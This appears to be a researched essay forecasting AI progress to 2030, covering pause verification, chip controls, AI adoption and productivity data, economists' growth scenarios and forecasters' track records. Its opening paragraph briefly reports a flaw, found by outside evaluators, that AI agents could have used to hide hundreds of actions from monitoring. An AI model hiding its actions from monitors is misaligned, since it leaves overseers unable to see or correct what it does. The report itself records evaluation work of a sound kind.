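Any agreement would also need verification. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could at least check whether a promised pause is happening. Their usefulness depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. METR, for example, could not publish most of its best evidence from Anthropic. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

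Perplexity could give companies a common measure, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that laboratories calculate it in different ways and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from internal code. A limit based on perplexity alone would also let a company keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, but it doesn't say who would verify compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules.

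A law could solve more of these problems, because it would remove the risk of a cartel case and bind companies that don't want to slow down. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed auditors to test models and have the power to block training or release. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. Zvi Mowshowitz supports both conditions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), though he considers Anthropic's safety standards inadequate.

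The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections have made such a law more likely, but Trump could veto it. If it were enacted, an agency would have to set thresholds for capabilities that researchers still struggle to measure. Even if Congress acts in 2027, the rules may come too late to affect the models that Lifland and colleagues most worry about. The rules could still make a large difference to AI progress in 2029 and 2030.

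American rules would not bind Chinese developers. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that in September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Neither measure limits training runs. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead so that the United States can slow down without falling behind. He supports three bills that would track exported Nvidia chips more closely, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. In early December, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bills in a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year.

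These controls could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The United States could slow down alone for about as long as its lead lasts. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation or an American government willing to fall behind.

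## What each path would mean for deployment and the economy

Restraint, chip shortages and the research feedback loop affect what AI systems can do, but the economy changes only when organisations use those systems, and adoption can take years. AI could therefore improve twice as fast until 2030 with little visible effect on economic growth, or it could stop improving while its economic effects continued to grow.

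### The steps between capability and growth

Suppose an insurer wants AI to handle claims. The model has to be reliable enough that staff can check its decisions faster than they could make them. The model and its mistakes together have to cost less than the staff time saved. The insurer also has to connect the model to old databases, settle who is liable for a wrong decision and change the jobs that come before and after claims handling. Staff who no longer process claims may move to other work or lose their jobs. The country produces more only if the time saved goes into something useful, at the insurer or elsewhere. The difference appears in national statistics only after many firms have done the same.

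Better models help most with the early steps. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, and a more efficient one costs less to run. Better models may also be easier to connect to old software, but they can't change liability law or decide which department gives up staff. Firms can do much of that work with models they already have. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists what they would expect if AI progress were slow. The median forecast was that AI would still assist with 8.0% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 3.4% in 2024.

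### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. Between 17% and 20% used it from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was just over 21% in the second quarter, according to a TechInformed report on a government working paper. Older figures are lower partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025, it covered only AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). It now covers any business function.

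The share also depends on whether one counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by workforce size, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. None of these figures measures how much of the work AI does.

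Firms have become good at predicting their own adoption. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and nearly the same share did. In the spring of 2026 the share expecting to use it was 20 to 23%, so firms did not foresee a sudden jump. If adoption keeps rising by about six points a year, roughly its recent pace, about half of US firms will use AI at the end of 2030. The share could be higher, because new technologies often spread faster in the middle of their adoption than at the start.

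### More code, but not much more software

AI's economic effects should appear early in software, because AI is unusually good at programming and developers adopted it quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

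He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and controlled for general trends using coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. With stricter controls for other month-to-month changes, the gain was 1.5-fold. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and pull requests got larger. There was hardly any gain on the company's older code.

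The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviews soon covered more of the code than human ones, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality had not obviously suffered by April. The developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact effect is uncertain. He and colleagues consider the company unusually well suited to AI and treat its gains as an upper bound. If such a company needs ten months, a model released in 2030 will have little effect on most firms' output before the decade ends.

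Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. These are their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

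| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone raised the number of releases by 10%, and the later agents brought the total increase to 30%. But most of the extra code never reached users as a new version of a program. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 across four large app marketplaces, though hardly at all in one of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

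*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in over 30 million commits. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised total code contributions by only 3.6%. It came out in January, so it does not cover the strongest agents.

### The dispute over young workers

If AI is already replacing people, the effect is likely to show up among junior office staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became widespread. Older workers saw little effect. The 13% is relative, so some of it may come from growth in the comparison jobs.

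Karger and colleagues describe several studies that complicate this explanation. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI caused the decline, firms that use it should have cut junior jobs more than firms that don't. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of US occupations had stayed broadly stable. Davis found that employment in the most exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

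The Danish result is the best evidence against blaming AI for the whole decline, because it compares employers directly. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when agents could do much more than earlier chatbots. Firms might also hire fewer juniors before adopting much AI, because they expect it to improve. Comparing hiring at firms that did and did not adopt agents in 2026 would help show how much AI contributed to the decline.

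### A formula for productivity gains

Economists often estimate AI's effect on growth by adding up savings task by task. They measure it with total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. For small changes,

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Making a task cheaper helps the economy in proportion to the task's share of total costs. If AI cuts costs by 20% on tasks that account for 10% of the total, the economy saves 2% of total costs and can produce about 2% more with the same resources.

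The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That gives 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the saving on the total cost of a task was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

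His inputs describe the AI of about 2023. The other two rows below use larger values, chosen to illustrate faster paths:

| | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Costs saved after ten years | Productivity growth added each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's values | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Steady progress, wider use | 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Fast progress, very wide use | 60% | 50% | 30% | 3.6 points |

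In the last row, the gain in output is larger than the saving in costs, because an economy that needs 30% fewer resources for the same output can produce 43% more with the same resources (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). If firms made the same changes in five years instead of ten, the annual figures would roughly double, so the speed of adoption matters as much here as the models' abilities.

Most published estimates are above Acemoglu's and well below the last row. Karger and colleagues cite estimates of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year by Aghion and Bunel and 0.25 to 0.6 by Filippucci, Gal and Schief. For labour productivity (output per hour of work), they cite an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. Arnon's estimate, based on a budget model from the Wharton business school, is much lower, at only 1.5% more economic output by 2035. These disagreements are mainly about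 how many tasks AI will affect, how much it will save and how quickly firms will use it.

### Why the remaining tasks matter

If AI made 60% of tasks free, costs would fall by 60% and the economy could produce 2.5 times as much (1 divided by 0.4). That gain would happen only once, because the other 40% of tasks would then account for all the costs, and further improvements in AI at the free tasks would add nothing. Growth would then depend on improving or automating those remaining tasks.

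This assumes that people can move from the automated tasks to the others. If they can't, the limit is much tighter. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, such as review. This means that when the relative price of one input falls by 10%, its use relative to the other rises by only about 2.5%. If the two inputs have equal weight, this elasticity gives

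output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the work done by AI and H is the human work, both relative to their starting levels. If AI produces twice as much code and people do the same amount of reviewing, output rises by 21%. If AI produces ten times as much, output rises by 26%, and no further increase in code can raise it above that. But if people also review twice as much, output doubles. Better AI can loosen this limit by taking over reviews, or by writing code that needs less of it.

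Models of explosive growth assume that machines can do every essential task. If some of those tasks still need people, doubling the number of machines less than doubles output, because the same number of people must work with twice as many machines. If machines can do everything, doubling their number can double output, including the output of new machines. Suppose each machine produces output worth its own cost every year, the economy invests 30% of its output in new machines, and 10% of existing machines wear out each year. The number of machines and total output would then both grow by 20% a year. If AI also does the research that improves the machines, growth can accelerate.

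*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several such forecasts. In one, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, capital can fully replace labour, the economy grows 18% a year and wages collapse. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes a review by Trammell and Korinek in which explosive growth lasts until scarce inputs such as energy or land limit production.

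Rapid progress in software and mathematics is poor evidence that explosive growth is near, because in economic models such growth also depends on robots that can build factories, power stations and other robots. In the OECD's fastest scenario, physical manipulation is still below human level in 2030, so many tasks would still need people.

### What economists expect on each path

In a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of the US economy under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

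The table gives the median forecasts of 69 economists, except in the row on AI experts, who are 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations. Forecasts are for 2030 unless marked otherwise, and growth rates are five-year averages. The participation figure for moderate progress comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

| | Latest figure in the survey | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
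|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given by economists | – | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Growth of output (GDP) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| The same, according to AI experts | 2.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Unemployment | – | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment, ages 20 to 24 | – | 9% | 10% | 11% |
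| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | – | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

Without assuming a scenario, economists gave a median growth forecast of 2.5% for 2030, close to the probability-weighted average across the three scenarios. Most baseline forecasts from governments and banks are nearer 2%.

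The 2030 figures are so close together partly because they average growth from 2025 to 2029, while the rapid scenario only has to arrive by the end of 2030. If growth stayed at 2.4% for four years and then jumped to 6.9%, the average would still be 3.3%. But timing can't explain the forecast of 3.5% for the late 2040s, when firms would have had two decades to adapt. Economists who gave reasons most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, adds that some doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

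That precedent is less reassuring in the rapid scenario, because no earlier technology could do most cognitive and physical work better than people. Economists seem to recognise this, since their forecasts for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress typically range from 1% to 7%. AI experts' median forecast for the same period is 5.3%, and their typical range extends to 9.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Only a small share of the 4,866 experts they invited took part, but adjusting the economists' answers to match the invited group made little difference.

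The unemployment figures understate how many people would stop working, because they leave out people who have given up looking for a job. Economists expect about 61.5% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030 if progress is slow, and about 59% if it is rapid. In a population of 270 million aged 16 and over, that is a difference of about six million people. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years, far above the economists' forecast of 6%.

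### The British scenarios for jobs and growth

The Government Office for Science describes larger effects than the economists do, and in its scenarios the same level of AI capability can lead to very different outcomes. In "Slow Burn", legal, social and reliability problems limit what organisations let AI do. The economy gains very little, and job losses mostly affect junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy. A fall in AI markets in 2028 temporarily slows growth without causing a recession. In "Open Frontier", AI is similarly capable, but cheap open models spread further. Productivity rises considerably, while technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most of those laid off find new work, often for less pay.

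The gap between the two scenarios with continued progress is wider still. In "Augmented Growth", firms mainly use AI to produce more, people stay involved in most tasks and overall unemployment remains stable. Economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s, and the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. In "Transformation Economy", most firms instead automate jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. People then spend less, and much of the profit goes to foreign AI companies, so Britain loses nearly all the growth it would have expected from advanced AI.

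More capable AI could therefore leave a country with slower growth than weaker AI would. This depends on consumer demand falling and profits going abroad. Less profit would leave the United States, because the leading AI companies are based there, and this is one reason not to apply the British results there directly. In "Take-Off", growth reaches the rates of the post-war boom even though unemployment rises above recession levels, because investment and spending by the owners of capital make up for lower spending by workers. US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so even this scenario is far below the 18 to 30% in the explosive-growth models.

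The table below combines these results with the economists' forecasts. The survey's scenarios don't match the OECD's four paths exactly. In software, the survey's slow scenario resembles what the best systems could already do in METR's tests in 2026, so it is a rough guide to both a slowdown and a stall. Neither source describes a full stall, so the first row is an inference from how adoption has worked so far.

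| Path of AI to 2030 | Use of AI | Economic growth | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Keeps rising as firms fit existing models into more of their work | Near the present trend, about 2% a year in the United States | Fewer openings for juniors in exposed occupations, little change in total employment |
| Slows | Wide but closely limited, or deep in a few digital sectors | 2.0–2.6% in the United States; a minimal to modest gain in Britain | Layoffs mainly in software, finance and office services, with lower pay for many who move |
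| Continues | Most remote work becomes possible to automate, and firms choose whether to keep people involved | About 2.6% in the United States, or 3.0% according to AI experts; in Britain, anything from early-2000s growth to almost no gain | Unemployment of about 5% in the United States; stable or at recession levels in Britain |
| Accelerates | Rapid adoption, with AI assisting about a quarter of US work hours | 3.3–3.7% on average in the United States; post-war boom rates in Britain; 18–30% only if AI can replace people almost everywhere | About 6% unemployment and falling participation in the United States; unemployment above recession levels in Britain |

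## What forecasters expect and how past forecasts turned out

Several organisations have asked large groups of people when AI will match human workers at almost everything. The median answers range from 2028 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the questions define "general" AI.

### When general AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. AI Impacts is a research group that surveys published AI researchers.

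| Forecast | When people made it | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | July 2026 | One system that passes a Turing test, a school maths exam and a language test, and plays an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stricter question | July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test | October 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms a top-tenth professional at 90% of the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2047 |
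| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | 2023 | Machines that could fully take over every occupation | 2116 |

The Metaculus dates come from its list of AGI questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) summarises what appear to be the weaker question's criteria, which include a score of at least 600 on the maths SAT. The stricter criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, include a Turing test, in which judges converse with a system and try to tell it from a person. The judges may use images and sound, and are instructed to try to expose the system as a machine.

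The last two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and both assume that science continues undisrupted. The surveyed researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task 69 years before machines can take over every occupation, even though an occupation is a set of tasks and the first ability should therefore imply the second. On Metaculus, the choice of definition changes the forecast by about four years.

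LEAP's date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057. Questions about what a panel will conclude are also easy to misreport. According to updates to its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an earlier LEAP question after a critic called titotal explained the error.

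Some disagreements remain even when forecasters use similar definitions. LEAP's experts gave general AI about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% of 25%), while the AI Futures Project's November forecast puts the chance of a similar milestone before 2028 at 35 to 65%. LEAP's cost limit and its requirement that panelists agree might explain a delay of a few years, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

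The LEAP groups also disagreed when they all answered the same question. Asked when a model would reach eight hours on METR's 80% time horizon, superforecasters expected 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The experts also expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling every seven months, but then to take three or four years for only 1.2 more doublings. Either they foresaw an abrupt slowdown or people predict dates more cautiously than levels. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. From there, the horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in about February 2027 if it doubled every seven.

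Metaculus forecasters became more optimistic about AI progress between February 2025 and July 2026, even though their forecast dates moved slightly later. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave October 2027 for the weaker question and July 2032 for the stricter one. By July 2026, the median for the weaker question was August 2028. Forecasts move later as time passes without the event, because the earlier dates are ruled out. In February 2025, forecasters gave the weaker system a 25% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If they had not changed their minds, their median would have reached about 2030 by July 2026, rather than August 2028.

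All these readings predate METR's November report on Anthropic. Individual forecasters have since moved their dates a long way. Zvi reports that Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

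### How earlier forecasts did

Some forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. The table combines his results with those from LEAP and a 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
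| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts), 23% (Todd) | 33% or 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (LEAP), 6 hours (Todd) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
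| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (2025 survey) | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems), end of 2025 | 62% (2025 survey) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (2025 survey) | 81% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a result of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, while Todd gives 53%. The institute's 33% represents five correct answers out of only 15, so each problem was worth almost seven points. Even so, a model reached the experts' forecast for 2030 soon after they made it.

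AI has advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take years. In November, Zvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis.

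Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a worse record for famous predictors. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, and Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman each missed one for 2025. But it collects the most prominent predictions, which are not a fair sample, and it counts predictions that came true late as failures. Amodei's missed prediction was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude passed that share at Anthropic by September 2026, less than a year late, though Anthropic is not a typical company.

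A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

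### Progress compared with *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expressed each result as a pace relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

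In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories and got about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but they trusted that figure less. In July they raised the overall estimate to roughly 75% because of new data, so its match with the earlier 75% is a coincidence.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, which moved their February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

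A single average doesn't show the large differences between measures, which can reverse quickly. In February, AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario, but in November Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that it was five months ahead. OpenAI's results on real research tasks, however, are far behind the scenario by Naam's figures.

### What past errors say about current forecasts

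Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores but not its effect on the wider economy. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with prize money found that people had predicted too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. However, AI companies' revenue was about twice what forecasters expected in the 2025 survey. The record is therefore a reason to raise forecasts of test scores and perhaps of AI sales, but not of economic growth.

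The errors are also not fully independent. Early in 2025, Todd didn't know whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Several of his forecasts were too low for this same reason. He also didn't allow for how quickly scores climb once they leave the bottom of a test's range. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

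Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, and others have been too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench's research engineering tasks, but that the same forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that experts' predictions for 32 milestones in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, were about right overall, although AI could write school essays before it could fold laundry.

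Forecasters who underestimated how much AI would speed up research may now overcorrect by giving too much weight to one report from one company. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites Ryan Greenblatt as one example of the surprise at METR's findings. He had expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

The error in a recent forecast gives a rough way to adjust longer-term ones. LEAP's experts expected the time horizon to double every seven months in 2026, but most estimates of the recent trend are near four months, so progress was about 1.75 times as fast as they expected. If their 2050 forecast for general AI contains the same error, it would arrive in 14 years instead of 24, in 2040. For it to arrive in 2028, progress would have to be 12 times as fast as they expect. A 2028 forecast therefore needs a separate argument, such as one based on a strong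 research feedback loop.

### Results to watch for in 2027 and 2028

The table gives results that would favour each path. "Slows" means half the pace since 2024, which is close to the OECD's "continues" scenario.

| Result | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's index, September 2027 | Below 170 | About 175 | About 182 | 197 or more |
| The same, September 2028 | Below 170 | About 182 | About 197 | 227 or more |
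| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2027 | Under 8 hours | About 17 hours | About 95 hours | Several hundred hours or more |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Nothing close by the end of 2028 | Nothing close by the end of 2028 | Between mid-2027 and mid-2028 | Before mid-2027 |
| Capacity of the world's very large data centres, end of 2028 | – | 52 gigawatts or less | 67 gigawatts or more | – |
| Three companies with five or fewer staff, each worth $10 billion | – | – | – | By the end of 2027 |

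The index thresholds extend Epoch AI's estimate of 15 points a year, and the horizon thresholds start from METR's 3.1 hours in May 2026. If the median superforecaster is right that the horizon won't reach eight hours until 2028, the result for 2027 will fall in the "stalls" column. The dates for a superhuman researcher come from the AI Futures Project's projections and, for the end of 2028, from Zvi. These dates are the hardest to check because companies keep most of the evidence private.

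The data-centre figures lie on the path from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to the forecasts for 2030, which are 92 gigawatts from LEAP's median expert and 62 gigawatts at the bottom of the International Energy Agency's range. They show whether the inputs to AI are still growing, not what AI can do. LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public all gave the tiny companies only a 5% chance of appearing by the end of 2027, so three of them would be a real surprise, but their absence would mean little.

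Public scores could also be low because developers or governments hold back stronger models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP has added a question about when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Outsiders could tell such a restriction, or a voluntary delay, from a technical slowdown only if embedded evaluators published scores for unreleased models.
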